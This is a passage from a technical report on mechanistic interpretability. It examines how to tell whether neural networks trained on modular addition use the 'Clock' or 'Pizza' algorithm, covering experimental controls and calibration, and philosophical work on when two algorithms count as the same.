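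The attention rate α can also affect gradient symmetricity directly. Lowering α while keeping the other weights fixed shrinks the part of attention that depends on the inputs, which tends to make the gradients more alike. Gradient symmetricity could therefore fall as α rises because a single mixed procedure uses more multiplication, without any switch between algorithms.

Comparisons at a single attention rate avoid this problem. The network of width 1,024 mentioned earlier had ordinary attention, a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156, so ordinary attention doesn't force a network to score as a Clock. But Zhong and colleagues don't say how many networks they trained to find it, so we can't tell how often that design produces a Pizza. They also followed a network with ordinary attention through training. Its isolated circles gave Pizza-like logits early on, but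 the pattern gradually disappeared. The design, data and starting weights were the same throughout, so only further training can account for the change.

### The networks without a label

Most of the networks in these experiments didn't have the circular embeddings that the Clock and the Pizza need. Circular embeddings appeared in 34.31% of the networks with one layer, 9.95% with two, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four.

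This selection matters because which networks are kept depends on the settings under study. Circular embeddings became rarer with depth, and non-circular networks also turned up at low attention rates. Suppose that at some low rate, half the networks use the Pizza algorithm, while the other half arrange their numbers along a line and use an unknown procedure. Filtering out the non-circular networks would leave only those that use the Pizza. It would then be correct to say that circular networks at that rate use the Pizza, but wrong to say that low attention makes networks use it.

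Two results suggest that the filter didn't create the boundary. A plot that includes the non-circular networks is noisier but comes from the same runs, so readers can check the trend. Zhong and colleagues also found very similar results, without a circularity filter, in the variant with an equals sign and in one with separate embeddings for the two positions. Neither result shows what the non-circular networks compute. A claim about how often a design produces an algorithm should include the share of networks that received a label at each setting.

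### Several seeds and a baseline

Comparing one Clock with one Pizza can't show whether their designs reliably produce different networks, because two networks of the same design may differ as much. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* notes that Nanda and colleagues' transformers used between three and eight frequencies. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute the wide range of gradient symmetricity among transformers with learned attention partly to how well each network's frequencies work together. Researchers therefore need to train each design with several seeds and compare the difference between designs with the usual difference within one.

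The training settings should also match. In Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' experiments they did not:

| Design | Learning rate | Penalty on squared weights |
|---|---|---|
| Learned attention | 0.00075 | 0.000025 |
| Constant attention | 0.00025 | 0.000001 |
| No attention (both designs) | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |

The penalty was 25 times as strong for learned attention as for constant attention, and 100 times as strong for the networks without attention. Training may therefore explain part of the gap between the transformers and the other networks. The similarity between the two kinds of transformer is harder to attribute to training, because it appeared despite different settings. In principle, though, the settings could have cancelled a real difference.

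Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also used 1,024 hidden neurons in each layer, where Model A and Model B had 512, and trained on small batches, where Zhong and colleagues used the whole training set at each step. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, wider networks kept using the Pizza algorithm at higher attention rates, so the larger hidden layer may have made the two kinds of transformer more alike. This evidence is only suggestive, because Zhong and colleagues also lengthened the embeddings when they widened their networks, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues kept theirs at 128 numbers.

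Statistical significance is a poor guide to how much two designs differ. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared neurons' preferred inputs, the distance was 0.034 between the two kinds of transformer and 0.289 between networks that add the embeddings and networks that place them side by side. The p-value (how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large) rounded to 0.0000 in both cases. With 20,000 neurons sampled from each design, even a tiny difference is statistically significant.

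These p-values are probably also too small. The 20,000 neurons came from at most 703 networks per design, an average of at least 28 per network. Neurons in the same network share a training run and a few frequencies, so they aren't independent observations. A better test would shuffle whole networks between the two designs and report the difference in units a reader can interpret, such as the typical angle between a neuron's two phases.

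### Changing only the learning rule

*Grokking Can Be Steered* describes a more controlled comparison. The researchers trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons and no attention to add modulo 31. The networks they compared had the same architecture, training pairs and starting weights, and differed only in the learning rule, meaning how error signals reach each neuron and how the optimiser turns them into weight changes.

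Some learning rules clearly changed what the network computed. For example, a network trained with feedback alignment, which sends errors back through fixed random weights, fitted every training pair but got almost every new pair wrong, so it had memorised the training data. Networks are harder to tell apart when they all answer new pairs correctly.

The main experiment equalised the learning signal across neurons. At each step, the researchers rescaled the gradient of every neuron's incoming weights in the first hidden layer to the average length for that layer, without changing its direction. Gradients of length 1 and 3 would both get length 2. They then measured how many neurons the trained layer was effectively using. If aⱼ is the length of neuron j's vector of outgoing weights, the effective number of neurons is

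(Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ².

Four neurons with lengths 1, 1, 0 and 0 count as 2²/2 = 2 effective neurons. Ordinary training gave about 154 effective neurons out of 256, and equalised training gave about 254. The training loss changed by at most a few percent, while accuracy on new pairs fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes its outgoing weights without changing the network's output, so measuring those weights alone can be misleading. The researchers therefore repeated the measurement with each neuron's outgoing weights multiplied by its average activation, because rescaling doesn't change the product. The effective share of neurons still rose, from 34% to 81%.

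They also traced the difference to one feature of training. The table shows the results of applying s, the factor that equalises a neuron's gradient, to the gradient, to weight decay, or to both.

| Gradient | Weight decay | Effective share of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 61% |
| Multiplied by s | Unchanged | 99% |
| Unchanged | Divided by s | 99% |
| Multiplied by s | Multiplied by s | 57% |

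The share rose only when the balance between a neuron's gradient and its weight decay changed. When a neuron's gradient is weak, weight decay shrinks its weights until it is nearly unused, which explains why ordinary training leaves a smaller circuit.

When the researchers pruned neurons in order of outgoing weight, smallest first, the ordinary network stayed above 90% accuracy until 62% of its neurons were gone, while the equalised network did so only until 20% were gone. When the networks were transferred to subtraction, the ordinary one learned it in 640 passes through the data and the equalised one in 1,540. An investigator who compared only circuit size, pruning or transfer could easily conclude that the two networks used different algorithms.

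### Calibrating the checks

To test whether the algorithm had changed, the researchers fitted the logits with waves in a + b − c, following the Clock formula. They calibrated this check on synthetic logits made from the Clock and Pizza formulas. Each set of waves explained 81% of the variance in the logits made from the other formula, so a good fit alone doesn't identify the right formula. They therefore added two checks that distinguish the formulas better.

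| Check | Clock | Pizza | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by Clock waves | 1 | 0.81 | 0.57 (ordinary), 0.42 (equalised) |
| Extra variance explained by adding Pizza waves | 0 | 0.19 | at most 0.0012 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.976 to 0.990 |

In the Clock and Pizza columns, the first two rows are for synthetic logits (the Clock's 1 and 0 follow from the formula), and the last row is for Zhong and colleagues' Models B and A, respectively. The second row is the most informative. Adding Pizza waves to pure noise also explained about 0.001 of the variance. If a trained network's logits were a mixture of the two formulas, 0.0012 would mean that the Pizza part had about 0.6% of the variance (0.0012 divided by 0.19).

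The first row is less informative than it looks, because with modulus 31, waves of all 15 frequencies can together represent any function of a + b − c. The Clock waves would therefore perfectly fit even a lookup table that gave 1 to the correct answer and 0 to every other. For the same reason, it means little that the fitted waves alone classified every new pair correctly. They would do so for almost any accurate network, because its average logit is highest where c = a + b.

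The training targets may also explain an outlier, a network in which the Clock waves explained 0.90 of the variance. It was trained with deep feedback control, a learning rule that nudges the outputs towards a target, in this case 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest. Training towards those targets would improve the fit whatever steps the network took, so the learning rule could have raised the score directly.

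When the researchers kept only the six strongest of the 15 input frequencies, accuracy was 86% in the ordinary network and 69% in the equalised one. With six random frequencies, it was 40% and 43%. These results add some evidence that both networks relied on a limited set of frequencies, which a lookup table would not do, although the equalised network spread its computation over more of them.

The researchers also used differences between seeds as a baseline. The logits of two ordinary networks with different starting weights had a correlation of only 0.446. Between learning rules, the correlations ranged from 0.427 to 0.467. Networks trained with different rules therefore agreed about as closely as networks trained the same way, so the low correlations alone don't show that their algorithms differ. CKA gave similar results, with 0.57 between ordinary networks, 0.74 between equalised networks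 and 0.69 between the two kinds. Such a baseline can hide a difference if one learning rule produces different algorithms from different seeds, because the variation within the rule then includes the difference being tested for.

The calibration covered only two candidates, and a torus network would pass the same checks as a Clock. These networks are more likely to use a torus, because they receive the two numbers side by side and have no attention layer in which to multiply them. The synthetic Pizza may also be too easy to identify. In Yip and colleagues' constant-attention network, the Clock formula explained 0.98 of the variance in the logits, so adding Pizza waves could explain at most another 0.02, compared with 0.19 for the synthetic Pizza. Calibrating on trained or hand-built networks whose steps are known, as Sun and Toneva did for permutations, would show whether a check can identify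 an algorithm when its logits depart from the ideal formula.

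## Where does a variant end and a different algorithm begin?

The comparison of learning rules treated circuit size as irrelevant to the algorithm. Every claim that two networks use different algorithms depends on similar decisions about which differences matter. Computer scientists disagree about these decisions even for ordinary programs, whose steps can be read directly, so the difficulty isn't only that networks are hard to interpret.

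The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise rule that would tell whether two programs express the same algorithm, and called the problem "probably pie-in-the-sky". In *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no such rule exists. They consider only programs that run one small step at a time without randomness or outside input, but a rule that fails for these programs also fails for any wider class that includes them.

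### Why no single rule fits every use

One obstacle is that competent people disagree about when a variant counts as a different algorithm. For example, Euclid's algorithm finds the largest number that divides two given numbers. Euclid repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger, while modern textbooks usually replace the larger number with its remainder after division by the smaller. A third version replaces the larger number with its distance to the nearest multiple of the smaller, above or below. The table shows all three on 84 and 30.

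| Version | Pairs of numbers held | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | (84, 30), (54, 30), (24, 30), (24, 6), (18, 6), (12, 6), (6, 6) | 6 |
| Remainder | (84, 30), (24, 30), (24, 6) | 6 |
| Nearest multiple | (84, 30), (6, 30) | 6 |

Mathematicians call all of these the Euclidean algorithm, although the last version never computes 24. By their usage, two versions of the same algorithm can compute different intermediate quantities.

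The answer can also depend on what the programs are for. Suppose one program computes g(x) and another uses the result to compute f(g(x)). We could store all of g(x) before starting the second program, or recompute each character of g(x) whenever the second program needs it and then discard it. If each program alone needs little memory and runs in time proportional to the length of its input, storing g(x) keeps the running time low but can take a lot of memory. Recomputing it saves memory, but the running time can grow with the square of the input's length. Someone programming a small device might call these different algorithms, while someone with plenty of time and memory might call the choice an implementation detail.

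Even one person with one purpose can have trouble deciding whether two algorithms are the same. A rule of the kind Shore wanted must be transitive, so if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by insertion (placing each paper among those already in order), and merging the stacks in pairs. For 64 papers, his method uses stacks of four. The table gives the largest number of comparisons needed for other stack sizes, as calculated for this report.

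| Papers per stack | Comparisons in insertion | Comparisons in merging | Merging's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 321 | 100% |
| 2 | 32 | 289 | 90% |
| 4 | 96 | 241 | 72% |
| 8 | 224 | 185 | 45% |
| 16 | 480 | 125 | 21% |
| 32 | 992 | 63 | 6% |
| 64 | 2,016 | 0 | 0% |

The top row is mergesort and the bottom row is insertion sort, which textbooks treat as different algorithms. Yet no single change of stack size seems large enough to turn one algorithm into another. The attention-rate experiments form a similar chain, since a small increase in the rate changes a network's procedure only slightly. A cut-off such as 98% gradient symmetricity sets a boundary at a point that the chain itself doesn't determine.

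### Definitions that choose a rule anyway

Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, agrees that the decision is subjective but still finds it useful to make. He defines an algorithm as a set of programs that are essentially the same, much as 3/5 and 6/10 are the same rational number. For example, two programs count as the same algorithm if they differ only in the order of two unrelated processes, or in whether the last round of a loop is run separately. Reordering the neurons within a hidden layer of a network is a comparable change, because none of those neurons uses another's output.

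In *Galois Theory of Algorithms* (2010), Yanofsky replies to Blass and colleagues by considering every systematic way of exchanging programs for others that compute the same function. Accepting none of these exchanges makes every program its own algorithm, while accepting all of them leaves one algorithm per function. Each collection of exchanges between these extremes gives its own notion of algorithm. His theorems cover only a restricted class of programs, but researchers comparing networks face a similar choice about which changes to accept. A researcher who accepts reordering and rescaling, but not a change of circle, has to count two Clocks with different circles as different algorithms.

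Moschovakis (2000), in *What Is an Algorithm?*, identifies an algorithm with a system of recursive equations, which define a function partly in terms of itself. For lists of more than one item, mergesort's main equation is

sort(u) = merge(sort(first half of u), sort(second half of u)).

Mergesort doesn't specify which half to sort first. A program has to sort one half first or both at once, so many programs implement mergesort, and none has a better claim than the others to be the algorithm. Two systems of equations describe the same algorithm if they differ only in the order of their equations and in how they encode the values they solve for. But Blass and Gurevich argue in *Algorithms vs. Machines* that a suitably abstract machine can also describe mergesort without such arbitrary details.

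Moschovakis's definition gives a precise rule only after someone has chosen the primitives, which are basic operations whose inner workings are not part of the algorithm. In *Elementary Recursive Algorithms*, he restricts the theory to algorithms built from specified primitives.

### Choosing the basic operations first

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn needed to choose which operations count as primitive to compare programs with human minds. A program is weakly equivalent to a person if it gives the same answers, and strongly equivalent if it also reaches them by the same algorithm. Strong equivalence depends on the functional architecture, which supplies the primitive operations. LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures* explains that researchers also need evidence that an operation is primitive in the system they are studying.

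This evidence is hard to get about human minds. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that processing times, verbal reports and similar data can't decide between computational models of the mind unless each kind of state in a model corresponds to a kind of brain state. Researchers can record every state of a trained network, but they still have to choose which operations to treat as primitive.

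Whether the Clock and the Pizza count as the same algorithm can depend on which operations are treated as primitive. If adding two angles is a primitive operation, they are the same, because both networks place the numbers on a circle, add their angles and read off the answer. If the primitives are addition, multiplication and absolute value, the algorithms differ. If the only primitives are weighted sums and ReLU, two networks that compute the same multiplication with different sets of neurons could count as using different algorithms.

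Very low-level primitives can also erase a difference between algorithms. Blass and colleagues consider programming a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, to run the subtraction and remainder versions of Euclid's algorithm on numbers written as tally marks. Such a machine would naturally divide by repeated subtraction, so the two versions can end up as the same program.

### What happens if the level stays open

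In an appendix to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva prove that two networks that give the same outputs on a task always share some description, even if it has only an input and an output. For instance, the sorting and counting programs from the first section both fit "read the list and report whether it contains a duplicate". If sharing a description at any level were enough, any two networks that computed the same function would count as using the same algorithm.

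The same theorem combines the two networks' circuits into a larger network, which runs them side by side and averages their outputs. Each original circuit is then a valid description of the larger network. So two descriptions can fit the same network without being equivalent, as with Méloux and colleagues' XOR network.

The theorem's final part concerns translations between circuits. One real number can encode two others, for example by interleaving the digits of 0.12 and 0.34 to give 0.1324. Sun and Toneva argue that if translations can combine numbers this way, and each circuit has a spare component, the circuits count as relabelled copies of each other. They conclude that a meaningful comparison has to fix a level of description, and they accept that one network will then have different descriptions at different levels.

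In *Mathematical Informatics*, Seiller (2026) builds these levels into the definition of an algorithm as a finite graph whose arrows represent operations on data. A program implements the algorithm if we can get the program by replacing each arrow with a smaller program for that operation. For example, a program that finds remainders by repeated subtraction implements both the subtraction and remainder versions of Euclid's algorithm, while one that uses long division implements only the remainder version.

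Implementation therefore orders algorithms from general to specific instead of sorting programs into separate classes. The Clock and the Pizza fit this pattern if we allow approximate matches. Both implement "place the numbers on circles, find the angle of their sum, read off the answer", but they find the angle differently. McCracken and colleagues' template is a general description of this kind. Asking how detailed a description two networks share is more informative than asking only whether their algorithms are the same.

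### Do most networks have an algorithm at all?

A network's full list of weights specifies a graph of operations, so Seiller's definition would count it as an algorithm. He considers such a description uninformative and adds a condition called succinctness. A program of size n has a succinct algorithm if it implements an algorithm of size at most f(n), where f(n)/n approaches zero as n grows.

Seiller states that the share of programs with a succinct algorithm tends to zero as programs get larger, and attributes this to a standard counting argument. Suppose programs have 100 binary digits and an algorithm counts as succinct if it has at most √100 = 10 binary digits. There are 2¹⁰⁰ programs but fewer than 2¹¹ succinct algorithms, so if each algorithm determines one program, fewer than one program in 2⁸⁹ has a succinct algorithm.

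However, Seiller's definition allows different programs to implement the same algorithm. In the definition's most basic form, an arrow's label is only a name, and any program can replace the arrow. Every program therefore implements a graph with a single arrow, so nearly every large program has a succinct algorithm. (This objection isn't in the paper.) Just before stating the result, Seiller mentions a fixed procedure for turning an algorithm into a program. The counting argument works if that procedure is part of the definition, but this again requires deciding in advance what the labels stand for.

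Even with this correction, the result is about programs in general, and training doesn't choose weights at random. Nanda and colleagues replaced most of a layer's activations with simple formulas and the loss rose by only 3%, so at least some trained networks have a much shorter approximate description. Seiller defers approximate implementation to future work and leaves open whether large trained networks have succinct algorithms.

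### Comparing practical dividing lines

Without a general rule, researchers have to rely on particular kinds of difference. The table applies five of them to the Clock and the Pizza, and to the programs that check for duplicates by sorting and by counting. The last column gives pairs that each criterion separates but that many people would call variants of one algorithm.

| Criterion | Separates Clock and Pizza? | Separates sorting and counting? | Variants it also separates |
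|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate quantities | Yes: angle sum or midpoint | Yes: ordered list or table of counts | Euclid's algorithm with ordinary remainders and with nearest multiples |
| Required operations | Yes: only the Clock multiplies its inputs | Yes: only sorting asks which item is larger | Euclid's algorithm by subtraction and by division |
| Growth of resources | Clearly only with one circle | Yes | Storing g(x) and recomputing it |
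| Inputs that cause errors | Mainly with one circle | No | Two Pizzas with different circles |
| Effect of an intervention | Yes | Yes, in the example below | Sorting a list in place and sorting a copy |

We can compare the programs by the resources they use. Moschovakis proves that mergesort needs at most n log₂ n comparisons when n is a power of two. Sorting a list of 1,024 items therefore takes at most 10,240 comparisons, plus 1,023 to check neighbours. The counting program updates its table at most 1,024 times.

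With one circle, the Pizza needs more numerical precision than the Clock. The gap between the Clock's correct logit and the next highest is 1 − cos(2π/p), which shrinks roughly as 1/p². For the most nearly opposite inputs, the Pizza multiplies this gap by sin(π/(2p)), so it shrinks roughly as 1/p³. These rates are calculated from the formulas for odd p. The contrast is less clear with several circles.

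Comparing errors can't distinguish sorting from counting, because both programs are correct for every list, but it can distinguish two Pizzas. With p = 59, a Pizza with k = 1 is weakest on pairs of numbers 29 apart, and one with k = 3 is weakest on pairs 10 apart. If limited precision makes both fail, they fail on different pairs even though they follow the same steps.

Interventions can also group programs in unexpected ways. Suppose a program is checking the list 7, 3, 9 for duplicates, and just after it reads the 7, we change that 7 to a 9 in the original list. The counting program has already recorded the 7, so it finds no duplicate. A program that sorts the original list in place gets 3, 9, 9 and reports a duplicate. But a program that copies each item before sorting gets 3, 7, 9 and, like the counting program, finds none. This intervention detects whether a program keeps its own copy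 of what it has read, which matters less to most people than whether it sorts.

For the Clock and the Pizza, the earlier swap of the y-coordinate after attention is more informative. The Pizza gave different answers for two sources with the same sum, which the Clock can't do.

The criteria disagree more clearly about the torus networks for modular addition. Like the Pizza, an ideal torus network only adds quantities computed from a and b before the ReLU, so it belongs with the Pizza by the criterion of required operations. With one circle, it handles nearly opposite inputs well, so it belongs with the Clock by the criterion of errors. Its intermediate quantities differ from those of both algorithms.

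Further measurements can't settle which grouping is correct, because the disagreement remains even when we know every step. In *Equivalence is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Gurevich and Huggins (1998) similarly replied to a proof by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport that two ways of dividing an algorithm into processes were equivalent. They argued that the right notion of equivalence depends on who is asking. For example, a researcher can group the torus with the Clock to predict which inputs fail when a network loses all but one circle, but has to keep all three apart to reuse an explanation of the first layer.

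### Networks that mix procedures

Even when the criterion is clear, a single label for a network can be false, because one network may use several procedures, as ordinary programs often do. Blass and colleagues describe the usual version of quicksort, a sorting method, which leaves short stretches of the list unsorted and finishes them with insertion sort. Programmers still call the whole program quicksort, although that name doesn't help explain the last stage.

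For a network, consider one Clock circle and one Pizza circle with different values of k, whose logits the network averages. The logit of the correct answer is

½ · [1 + |cos(w(a − b)/2)|],

where w belongs to the Pizza circle. This never falls below ½, and in the ideal case the network makes no errors. It depends only on a − b, so distance irrelevance is 0, as for a pure Pizza. But if both circles contribute equally to the gradients and lie in perpendicular planes, gradient symmetricity is 0.5, far below the 98% that Zhong and colleagues required of a Pizza. (Both scores are calculated from the definitions.) The measures conflict because neither label describes the whole network.

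Labeling each circle separately would be accurate here. Isolating the circles would show that only one has weak logits for nearly opposite inputs. In other networks, the right unit to label may be a layer or a kind of input. The small transformers in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* follow one of two rules depending on a cue, so each cue needs its own label.

Labelling components separately doesn't work when one component blends two procedures. In some transformers with learned attention, a few neurons combine a plain sum of waves with a wave that requires multiplying the inputs. A graded score, such as the share of the neurons' input variance due to multiplication, describes these neurons better than either label. The share of comparisons made during merging in Blass's exam sorting is another such score.

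An overall graded score can, however, hide how the procedures are distributed across a network's components. A network with one pure Clock circle and one pure Pizza circle might have the same overall score as a network in which both circles blend the two, so it helps to report the score for each component.

When procedures run in parallel, we also can't infer from their shares whether the network depends on both. In the two-circle example, the correct logit stays strong for every pair when we remove the Pizza circle, but drops to almost zero for some pairs when we remove the Clock circle. The network therefore depends more on the Clock circle, even though the two circles have equal weight in the average.
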